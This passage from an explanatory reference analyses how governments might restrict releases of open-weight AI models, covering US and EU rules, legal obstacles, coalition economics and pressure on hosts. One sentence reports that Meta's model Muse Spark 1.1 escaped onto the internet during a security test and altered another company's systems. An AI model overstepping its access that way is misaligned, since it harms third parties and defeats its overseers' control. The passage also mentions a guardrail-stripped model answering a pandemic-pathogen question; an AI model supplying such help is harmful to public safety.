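Under a test-before-release rule, a developer would give examiners a finished model and publish the weights only if the model passed. Industry leaders disagree about who the examiner should be. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power from its first day to block a release. Hassabis prefers something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a body that American brokers fund and the government oversees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants an American-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies and use access to frontier models as leverage.

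A government agency has legal authority and secret information about threats, while an industry-funded body can pay the salaries that good testers now command. But industry funding creates a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares this arrangement to that of the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. It recommends funding standard-setting only with neutral, non-industry money. An industry-funded body would also be a prime target for spies because it would hold unreleased models from every leading laboratory.

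None of the three leaders has proposed a specific failing score. Examiners should at least remove an open-weight model's safeguards before testing it, because some users will remove them. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy (2026) describes this test in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, but argues that removable safeguards are still worth requiring and notes that fine-tuning can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. That comparison is a little generous to open-weight models, because the developer of a closed model can monitor what its customers fine-tune and cut them off.

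The same test could therefore give different results for open and closed versions of a model. The closed version might pass because its developer screens requests and bans abusers. The open version could pass only if the model lacked the dangerous skill even after some fine-tuning. This difference arises because developers give up control over how a model is used when they publish its weights, though open developers would complain of a double standard.

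A failed model need not stay closed forever. Under staged release, a developer first gives access to a small group or through an API, and publishes the weights only if no serious problem appears over a sufficient period. Moonshot already waits a short time, less than two weeks, between launching a model and publishing its weights, and a government could ask for longer. AISI published its K3.1 Pro results 46 days after the model went on sale, although the testing may have taken less time. Someone must also have the power at each stage to stop the next one, or staged release would only delay publication.

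The developer would need a way to appeal, because benchmarks can contain mistakes and an examiner may take a memorised answer for a real skill. A wrongful delay would lose the developer of a harmless model some weeks of business, but a government cannot undo the release of a dangerous one. That is a reason to keep the weights private during an appeal and to give the appeal a short deadline. Judges with security clearances would also help, since a developer cannot easily contest a failing score on a test it is not allowed to see. Executive Order 14409 offers no appeal, and its final section says that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

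### Where the American proposals stand

The United States has only a voluntary review, so a developer that wants to publish dangerous weights can skip it. Under Executive Order 14409, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models.

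The order does not distinguish between open and closed models. Officials added the exemption for open weights later, in the framework they wrote to carry out the order. They previewed the framework to companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on 4 August, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the exemption the next day. According to Fortune (2026), the framework covered closed models that were state-of-the-art and posed national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either term. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would run the reviews.

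The exemption may not have lasted. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might include open-weight models, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*. By 13 August the White House was preparing to include them, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). It finished the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition had written to Trump the day before to request its release (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

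MacCarthy argues that the exemption never made sense, citing Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2, which would have exempted it from review under the August framework. MacCarthy is surely right that publishing a model is a poor reason to test it less. MacCarthy also calls the framework voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses might face export controls. The threat of export controls would work better on Meta than on Moonshot.

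*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Hassabis published on 14 July, goes further. It suggests that developers at first share their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests prove reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The rule could apply to open and closed models from any country. Hassabis told Axios (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that within 18 months open models could have today's hacking capabilities, and much worse biological and nuclear ones.

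Within days the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was involved in developing. Officials circulated a draft order creating a self-regulatory organisation for AI companies, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Even if the order were revived, a condition on American deployment would only affect who could offer Moonshot's model to Americans, and would not stop the company from uploading the weights in Beijing.

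On 29 September, Trump instead announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. The one-page text asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", which involve outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that the accord leaves room for future laws and that Amodei called it only "a start". PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) points out that companies do not have to publish their audits and face no penalty for breaking the accord. Meta and Nvidia publish open-weight models, so the accord could still influence some American releases, but no Chinese company signed it.

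### What the EU requires

Among these examples, only the EU has binding rules, and they cover open-weight models. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to fine their developers began a year later. The Act requires developers of ordinary open-source models to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training data, but it excuses them from most of the technical documentation that closed developers must prepare.

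A model loses this exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk above 10^25 FLOP, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The hypothetical model with 50 billion active parameters would therefore lose the exemption. Its developer would have to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A model can also lose the exemption because of its licence. The Commission's guidelines do not treat a licence as open-source if it requires some commercial users to obtain separate permission, so K3 probably does not qualify for the exemption.

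Most of these duties apply to the developer's own conduct, and the developer does much of the testing itself. The Act does not require the Commission to approve a model before release. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025. Özcan and colleagues note that the code applies to both open and closed models and stresses safeguards before release because developers can hardly monitor open weights afterwards. France's Mistral, which publishes weights, reportedly committed to the code.

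If a developer breaks the rules, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, which is a powerful sanction for a closed model. Recalling an open-weight model would remove the official download page but not the copies people had already downloaded, so the threat of penalties has to deter the developer before it releases the weights. That threat is likely to work best on companies with customers or staff in Europe. A developer that makes little money there has less to lose, and the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in the EU.

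### Legal obstacles in the United States

To block a release, the US government might first turn to export law, which the Commerce Department used in June to restrict access to two of Anthropic's closed models. But the export regulations generally do not apply to "published" technology and software, meaning material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting material on a public website counts as publishing it, so the release the government wants to block can itself put the weights outside the regulations.

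The Commerce Department wrote this exclusion and could narrow it, as it has already done for some encryption software and files for 3D-printing guns. A similar exception for weights above a capability threshold seems possible in principle. But Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are public, export controls can affect only the goods and services people need to use them. A Just Security article argues that controls on open models would have gaps and reduce US influence, and favors deciding how to release each model according to its risks.

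The First Amendment is the harder obstacle. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program without first getting an export licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeal panel ruled that source code was expression and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get government permission before speaking. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but never issued a new ruling because the government relaxed its rules. Another appeal court reached a similar conclusion about source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), but added that the government could still regulate what code does if it had a strong enough reason.

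Neither case settles whether weights are speech. Unlike source code, weights aren't written by programmers, and almost nobody can read them. The Abundance Institute told NTIA that weights communicate information to a computer, as compiled programs do, and that people have a right to publish them. But the *Bernstein* panel limited its opinion to source code and did not address compiled programs, so comparing weights to code helps open developers less than they sometimes suggest. NTIA also cites legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights.

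A careful government would prepare to lose that argument. The *Bernstein* panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, no firm deadline and no court reviewing their decisions. A written standard, a 30-day limit and a quick appeal to a judge would address much of this objection and be sensible anyway. A rule with a classified threshold that officials can change at will would be the most likely to fail in court.

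In a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president broader authority over foreign commerce. But Congress exempted "information or informational materials" in any format from that authority, listing publications, films and CD-ROMs among its examples. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok. A company that wanted to keep hosting Kimi could argue that importing a file of weights is no different from importing a film or CD-ROM. The government would reply that a model that breaks into networks is a tool rather than a publication. The exemption also doesn't cover some materials that export law already controls.

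A new statute would be a much stronger legal basis for restricting models than the executive branch's existing powers. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. A statute that restricted models based on what they can do, regardless of the opinions they express, would also have a fair chance of surviving a court challenge.

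### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Opponents of restrictions often point to encryption, which the American government treated as a weapon until the 1990s. Companies could generally export only products with weak keys, typically 40 bits long. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with much stronger encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book, which people could legally export and then scan to recreate the program.

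The fixed threshold also became outdated. In 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, used a network of about 250 computers to break a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals who could offer strong encryption. The government largely abandoned the policy in January 2000, but software kept supporting the weak keys, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force many websites to use them. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* draws on the history of export controls to warn that controlling too much can be as harmful as controlling too little.

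The encryption precedent is a good warning about fixed numbers and files that anyone can copy, but it is less convincing as proof that restrictions on AI models must fail. Strong encryption mainly protects people, and the government's chief complaint was that it made spying harder. K3.1 Pro can help defend a network, but it can also attack one for $42. Printing K3's weights in a book would not work either, because at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page, they would fill about a billion pages.

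The biggest difference between encryption software and advanced AI models is who can make them. A good programmer could write an encryption program from published mathematics on a home computer, so foreign versions appeared quickly and cheaply. Training a model as capable as K3.1 Pro takes a large supply of advanced chips and a skilled team, and few companies have both. Governments therefore have far fewer developers to regulate than they did in the 1990s, but several of the most important are in China, where American and European release rules have little force.

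## Why one developer outside the coalition can undo a restriction

Even if the United States and its allies passed strict release rules and every company under their jurisdiction obeyed, anyone could still download whatever models Chinese companies chose to publish. OpenAI's history shows how little one developer's restraint can matter. The company published no open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in August 2025. But by January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), DeepSeek had released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as OpenAI's closed o1 on several benchmarks.

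### The minimum-lag model

The following model is an illustration devised for this reference, and its numbers are invented. Several developers publish weights, and each trails the frontier by a fixed number of months, L. Anyone who wants the most capable open-weight model simply downloads it from the developer with the smallest lag, so the lag that matters to the public is:

open lag = min(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

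If the open lag is five months, a skill that first appears in a closed model in January is available to everyone in June. A restriction that delays each developer by d months (zero for those it does not affect) gains:

gain = min(L₁ + d₁, …, Lₙ + dₙ) − min(L₁, …, Lₙ)

Outsider A trails by 5 months and Outsider B by 6, both within the range that AISI measured for hacking skills. An American developer trails by 9 months and a European one by 12.

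| Policy | Outsider A | Outsider B | American | European | Open lag | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 5 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 5 | – |
| Stop both allied developers | 5 | 6 | No release | No release | 5 | 0 |
| Slow A by 3 months | 8 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| Slow A and B by 3 months | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 3 |
| Slow A and B by 6 months | 11 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Slow A and B by 6 months and stop both allied developers | 11 | 12 | No release | No release | 11 | 6 |

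Stopping the allied developers gains no time, because A's model is already better than theirs. Slowing A by three months, or even bankrupting it, gains only one month, because people switch to B. A sanction on a single company can never gain more time than that company's lead over the next-best publisher, which is a reason to doubt plans aimed at Moonshot alone.

Slowing both outside developers by six months gains only four months, because the American model is then the best one available. Adding an allied release rule gains two more months. The same rule gained nothing by itself, because allied release rules matter only once the coalition has slowed or stopped outside releases.

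American export policy has faced this problem since the start of the Cold War. Washington recognised that its controls on military goods would fail if other countries sold the same goods freely. In 1949, the United States and its allies therefore set up the Coordinating Committee (CoCom) to run a joint embargo, according to a National Academies history. By 1988, as the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains, American law barred the government from maintaining national security controls alone unless the item had no foreign source. The current U.S. Code is less strict, but it still describes controls by one country on widely available items as generally less effective. Limits on how much a foreign supplier can deliver, which matter for goods such as machine tools, do not apply to model weights, because a single upload can supply the whole world.

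### Where the model is too simple

Developers learn from each other, so their lags are not fully independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that closed developers often adopt techniques from open-weight models, and that improvements in closed systems often inform open research. If losing access to American weights slowed both outsiders by half a month, stopping the allied developers would gain half a month instead of nothing. The effect is probably small while the outsiders are ahead, because developers usually learn more from better models than from worse ones. The models better than theirs are closed, and a rule on open weights would not stop anyone from distilling them. But if an American company published a model stronger than K3.1 Pro, that release would set the open lag and give outsiders something to learn from, so an allied rule would matter immediately.

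An allied rule could also help developers outside the coalition. A Just Security article argues that ending American open-weight development probably would not slow Chinese progress and would shift the spread of open AI toward Chinese models. In *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, Chow (2026) reads the July industry letter as a similar warning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that demand would move to less transparent suppliers. If the extra revenue and feedback from that demand cut A's lag from 5 months to 4.5, the coalition would have shortened the open lag by restricting its own companies.

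This drawback is real but easy to exaggerate. People who download weights and run them at home usually pay the developer nothing. Moonshot was short of computing capacity after K3's launch, so extra demand does not quickly lead to a better model. And under a targeted restriction, most customers could keep using weaker American open-weight models.

The open lag also measures when weights become available, which may be before a particular criminal can use them. MacCarthy likens the claim that bans on open weights are useless to the slogan that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them. MacCarthy argues that gun bans have still improved public safety, and that most people would need Hugging Face or an American cloud company to obtain or run a dangerous model. This is a good argument that a domestic ban would reduce casual misuse. The comparison with guns is a little generous to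 bans, though, because one surviving copy of the weights can replace every copy that a platform deletes, whereas a gun that police seize is gone. MacCarthy accepts that the remaining problem is companies, data centres and users outside American jurisdiction.

How much an extra month of lag helps depends on how long defenders need. Suppose software companies take four months to find and repair the flaws that a new model can exploit. An open lag of five months is enough, and three more months add little. If the companies take seven months, a five-month lag leaves them two months short, and three more months close that gap. Averages can mislead because the small, badly defended networks that K3.1 Pro might break into are probably the slowest to install repairs.

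Biological defences could take much longer. Amodei's July post for Anthropic cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. If a defence took three years, lengthening the lag of open models from five months to eight would only cut the dangerous period from 31 months to 28.

Some harms also require only a fixed level of capability. Someone trying to make a virus may need only a certain amount of help, and once an open-weight model can provide it, that help remains available however far the frontier advances. Delaying such a model by three months means three fewer months of danger. That is useful, especially if governments use the time to improve vaccines or the screening of DNA orders, but preventing the harm altogether would require blocking every release at that level indefinitely.

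### Weakest links and best shots

The minimum-lag model is an example of a problem that economists studied long before open-weight AI. Everyone can enjoy a public good, whoever pays for it. In the textbook case, the amount of the good is the sum of everyone's contributions, as with cuts in carbon emissions. A "best-shot" good depends only on the largest contribution, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success may be enough. A "weakest-link" good depends only on the smallest contribution, as when landowners each build part of a sea wall and the water comes in over the lowest part.

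The capability available to the public follows the best-shot rule, in which the largest contribution sets the outcome, although here the outcome is partly a public harm. The delay before that capability becomes available, called the open lag, follows the weakest-link rule. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) gives that rule as X = min(xᵢ), where xᵢ is each person's contribution. For the open lag, the contributions are each developer's months of delay, so the shortest delay sets the lag. The paper also describes intermediate cases, where the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones have some weight. The real situation is one of these if outsiders learn a little from American releases.

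Encouragingly, weakest-link goods give people less reason to free ride, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it, because others cannot make up for their failure to contribute. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) expected free riding to be least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

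But this helps only up to the level the least willing participant wants. In Hirshleifer's two-person case, each person matches the other's contribution up to a personal maximum, so they end up at the lower of the two maximums. The efficient amount is usually higher. Suppose Beijing would be content with an open lag of five months and Washington wants twelve. Washington has no reason to hold American developers back longer than five months, because the extra restraint would achieve nothing. To get a longer lag, Washington has to change the incentives of Beijing or the Chinese developers.

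### Clubs that penalise non-members

Climate economists have studied for decades how governments can change each other's incentives when no world government can force them to cooperate. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that agreements among many countries could do little better than no cooperation at all. According to Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, how many countries is too many depends on the problem, with three being too many for some and 200 few enough for others. Only a few countries have companies that can train a model like K3.1 Pro, which is encouraging but does not guarantee that they would cooperate.

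*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club whose members would charge a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. In its simulations of 15 regions, none joined without a tariff. In one example, the carbon price is $25 a ton and every other high-income country is already in the club. Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off with no tariff on non-members, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff.

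The tariff works partly because it benefits the countries that impose it. Nordhaus lists four conditions for a successful club: the members share some benefit, each gains more than it gives up, they can exclude or penalise outsiders with little harm to themselves, and none wants to leave. A coalition on open weights would have the most trouble penalising outsiders. It cannot deny them the benefit of a world with fewer dangerous models, so it would have to withhold something else, such as trade, and that could hurt its own businesses.

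A club can also fail by demanding too much. When Nordhaus tested a target carbon price of $100 a ton, some regions stayed out even at his highest tariff, 10%. At medium tariffs, so few joined that the global average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. This favours a targeted restriction. A developer might accept holding back models with the most dangerous hacking or biological skills, but resist a ban on all models near the frontier even if it faced sanctions.

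The simulations assume that non-members do not retaliate, which would be a risky assumption about China. Eichner and Pethig (2015) also studied a threat to embargo countries that stay out of a climate agreement. They found that the threat could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending on how the countries differed. In some cases an embargo would have stabilized the agreement, but the threat to impose it was not credible. Payments between members could sometimes make it credible.

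The best precedent for a successful threat is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It bans members from trading those chemicals, and products containing them, with non-members. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that members never had to impose the ban because the threat was enough. The threat was credible because a ban would have helped members by keeping production from moving to non-members. The treaty also offered rewards through a fund that paid developing countries' costs of complying, to which richer countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. The Kyoto Protocol's main penalty, by contrast, was a deeper cut in a later period, and the offending country had to agree to the limit for that period.

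Because emissions add up, a climate club that covers most of the world's emissions can achieve a large part of the benefit. A coalition on open weights would lack this advantage. In the minimum-lag example, a coalition that restrained B and both allied developers but left out A would gain nothing.

### What an effective coalition would need

The coalition would have to cover every developer that could otherwise publish too soon. To reach an open lag of T months, it must add at least T − L months to the lag of each developer whose current lag, L, is shorter than T. In the example, a target of 8 months requires delaying A by three months and B by two, but does not require delaying the allied developers. A target of 11 months requires delaying A by six months, B by five and the American developer by two. Any target beyond 12 months requires delaying all four. The coalition would also need to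 revise its list of developers regularly. For example, Xiaomi, better known for its phones, is already one of Moonshot's main rivals.

The coalition could cover a developer without its government joining, either by persuading the company directly or by restricting something it needs for training. But if one capable company can avoid all of these measures, how far it lags behind the others limits what their restraint can achieve.

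Allied governments could pass a rule that takes effect only once the main outside developers are under similar limits, so that they don't restrain their own companies for nothing. Many treaties work this way. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* notes that such treaties come into force only after a minimum number of countries ratify them, especially where the temptation to free-ride is strong. The rule should use the same capability threshold for everyone. If Washington punished Moonshot for publishing a model while Meta was free to release an equally dangerous one, Beijing could easily object that the rule was unfair. Barrett warns that using blunt trade restrictions to enforce an unfair agreement might only start a trade war.

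The expected penalty also has to exceed what the developer gains by publishing:

probability of the penalty × cost of the penalty > gain from releasing

If publishing a model is worth $200 million to a company and the penalty would cost it $500 million, the threat works only if the company thinks the chance of punishment is above 40%. The gain from publishing includes users, prestige and the value of having other firms host the model. It may also include favour with the company's own government, which could compensate the company for any penalty. A penalty can also be the loss of a benefit. MacCarthy suggests making compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the American market, for open and closed models alike. That would matter more to a company with many American customers than to one that earns most of its money in China.

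Barrett observes that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe, so a larger penalty is not always better. Barrett's example of a credible threat comes from a dispute over American steel tariffs. After the World Trade Organization ruled against the tariffs, the European Union prepared its own on politically sensitive goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the next presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start in December 2003.

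Punishing a release of weights would be harder. Bush could end the dispute by removing the steel tariffs, but Moonshot could not end one by deleting K3, because others would still have copies. The coalition would be punishing the company only to deter the next release, and members who were losing money might prefer not to punish it. Agreeing in advance on an automatic penalty would reduce that temptation.

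Finally, the coalition has to be able to detect violations. The release of weights is easier to detect than many other things governments try to control, because a developer that wants people to use its model has to tell them where to download it. Establishing that the model is above the threshold takes longer, as it did with K3.1 Pro. Attribution could be harder still, because a company might publish through an anonymous account or a firm in another country, or claim that thieves leaked the file. If the coalition required proof that the company meant to publish, a staged leak might go unpunished. Punishing every leak would give developers a strong reason to guard their weights, but it would sometimes punish the victim of a real theft.

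## Pressure on the platforms, cloud providers and data centres that run the models

If a coalition cannot stop Moonshot from publishing a model, it can still pressure the companies that store the weights and run them for customers. Many of these companies are American, including Amazon, Microsoft and Hugging Face, so Washington could act on them without Beijing's agreement. How much this would achieve depends mainly on how many people can run the model without these companies.

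### From the repository to the user

Washington could try to order Hugging Face to delete the weights that Moonshot uploads there. Deleting Moonshot's own page would not be enough, because at least one other user has posted a copy of the K3 files on the site. Hugging Face could find exact copies fairly easily, but it has no control over ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* also mentions torrents, which let users pass files directly to one another. Anyone with the equipment to run K3 can find a torrent, so deleting the files would mostly hinder people who would struggle to run the model anyway.

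Most users send their requests to a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines, instead of downloading the weights. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba. Microsoft's customers could use Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three days of its release through Fireworks AI, a smaller host that sells on Microsoft's platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

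Even Moonshot's own service depends partly on American companies. IT168's *月之暗面Kimi借助亚马逊云科技推进全球业务发展* (2026) reports that Moonshot uses Amazon's data centres in several regions to serve customers around the world. An order to Amazon could therefore disrupt Moonshot's direct sales outside China as well as Amazon's own.

Resellers and marketplaces such as OpenRouter pass requests on to hosts. The US government could order OpenRouter to drop K3, but its customers could then go straight to a host, so an order to the hosts would have more effect.

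Many people use Chinese models inside other products, perhaps without knowing it. Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its coding tool Cursor, on a version of Kimi, and Airbnb's customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). A government could order these companies to switch models. Such an order would be harder to enforce against companies that run a model on their own servers, because regulators cannot easily see what runs in a private data centre. Thomson Reuters, for example, told reporters that it had "substantially retrained" Qwen and runs it entirely on its own systems.

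### How much hardware the largest models need

A computer needs enough memory to hold all of a model's weights:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 4 bits each, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. AI companies run models on accelerators, chips that combine fast computation with fast memory. A common type holds 141 gigabytes, so the parameters need ten of them (1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9). The actual download is 1.56 terabytes, which would take twelve.

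That leaves very little memory for the intermediate results that the accelerators have to store for every conversation in progress, and a single K3 conversation can run to a million tokens. Amazon's instructions, reposted in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS*, call for a server with eight Nvidia B300 accelerators, each with about twice as much memory. Customers have to reserve these servers in advance.

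K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, but this does not reduce the memory it needs. The model consists largely of 896 "experts". It uses 16 at a time, and the selection changes from one token to the next. Someone could keep the weights on an ordinary drive and load the parts needed for each token, but that means reading about 52 gigabytes each time. At 7 gigabytes a second, a million tokens would take 86 days.

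A server with two terabytes of ordinary memory and no accelerators could do much better. If it reads from memory at 400 gigabytes a second, it can produce at most about eight tokens a second, or a million in a day and a half. Processing long inputs would slow it down further. It might still be fast enough for one attacker willing to wait, though not for serving thousands of customers.

Hosts are a chokepoint for cheap, fast access to the largest models, though determined users can manage without them. A host spreads the cost of its accelerators over many customers, while a private user pays the full cost of its own, even when they are idle. Analysts cited in China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) think most companies would struggle to run K3 themselves.

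Smaller files weaken the chokepoint. Compression can store each parameter in fewer bits, which somewhat reduces quality. A developer can also distil a large model into a small one, though this usually reduces performance on hard tasks more than compression does. Some recent models are much smaller even without these steps. Beam, which the American startup Reflection AI released in October, has 501 billion parameters, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

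| Model | Bits per parameter | Memory for weights | 141-gigabyte accelerators, before working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 4 | 1,400 GB | 10 |
| Kimi K3, compressed further | 2 | 700 GB | 5 |
| Beam | 4 | 251 GB | 2 |
| Hypothetical distilled model with 30 billion parameters | 4 | 15 GB | 1 |

The hypothetical small model would fit on a good gaming computer. It would not match K3 today, but small models keep improving. Once a model of that size can break into a company network, its users will not need a host.

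### The ICTS rules and their precedents

The ICTS rules let the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* proposes using them to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs, and describes two precedents.

In June 2024 the department banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. It argued that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to its users' computers. It did not need to show that the software worked badly. The department could issue a similar order against Moonshot, but customers could then switch to DeepSeek or Z.ai.

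The connected-vehicle rule of January 2025 covered a whole category of technology from any company under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. A similar AI rule could cover every Chinese model above a certain test score. Just Security suggests using test results to decide which models, developers and uses to restrict.

The precedents do not fit open weights perfectly, because antivirus software and connected cars keep communicating with outside servers, while a copy of K3 in an American data centre need not contact Moonshot. The government would have to base its case more on flaws in the model itself, for which there is some evidence. The security firm CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned topics that Beijing considers sensitive.

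ICTS rules also depend on the supplier's nationality, so they could not cover an American model. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, another Just Security article, proposes that every model pass safety tests before entering the American market. That is closer to a targeted restriction, but would probably need a new law.

Congress exempted "informational materials" from the emergency powers on which the ICTS rules rest. According to Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope*, Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that courts might treat a plain download of weights as exempt information. A host that downloads a model without dealing with its developer could use this defence.

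### What K3's licence changes

Moonshot's K3 licence makes that defence harder for the largest hosts. It sets special terms for "Model as a Service" businesses, which let other people run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over the inputs, settings or training data. If such a business and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The threshold counts all of their revenue, so Amazon would need an agreement however little it earned from K3.

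The clause does not apply to companies that use K3 only internally, merely relay requests to another host, or build it into specific features of their own products. It also exempts access through Moonshot's official products or a certified partner. The licence for Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, had no such clause. It only added a requirement that very large products display the model's name (Willison, 2026).

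Moonshot wanted the agreements so it could earn money from hosting. China Money Network reports that Moonshot sought up to 30% of cloud providers' revenue from K3. Amazon added K3 to Bedrock on 21 September under a revenue-sharing deal, according to *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (Lü, 2026).

These contracts give Washington something more definite to prohibit. A company that pays Moonshot a share of its revenue can hardly deny dealing with Moonshot, and sanctions on Moonshot would make the contract illegal. "With revenue comes regulability," as Interconnected puts it. If Washington banned the contracts, a large American host would have to stop selling K3 or break the licence.

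The advantage might not last, however. Moonshot could drop the clause from its next model, giving up some income to keep its American hosts. Companies that use K3 internally never needed a contract, so they could still argue that they had only downloaded information.

### Procurement bans, customer checks and liability

The government has much more freedom over what it buys. The defence authorization act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High Flyer, from its systems, and bars contractors from using it to carry out Pentagon contracts. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* allows exceptions for research, testing and critical missions. It also requires the Pentagon to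 consider excluding AI from other Chinese companies, but does not ban Kimi outright.

A contractor could use DeepSeek for its other customers, but keeping two systems apart is inconvenient, so some companies will drop the model entirely. A procurement ban therefore affects the model's use well beyond the contracts it covers.

Congress is considering broader bans. Zhou reports that the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 names ten developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Xiaomi. It also covers models derived from theirs by fine-tuning, compression, merging or distillation. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would apply to the whole federal government and to software built on Chinese models. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House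 had passed its version of the defence bill, but only a committee had passed the Senate's version.

Without the wording on derived models, a company could evade the rule by retraining Kimi slightly and renaming it. The rule will be harder to enforce against distilled models. A regulator can compare two sets of weights for signs of copying, but a distilled model has its own weights, and its developer may have trained it on the outputs of several models.

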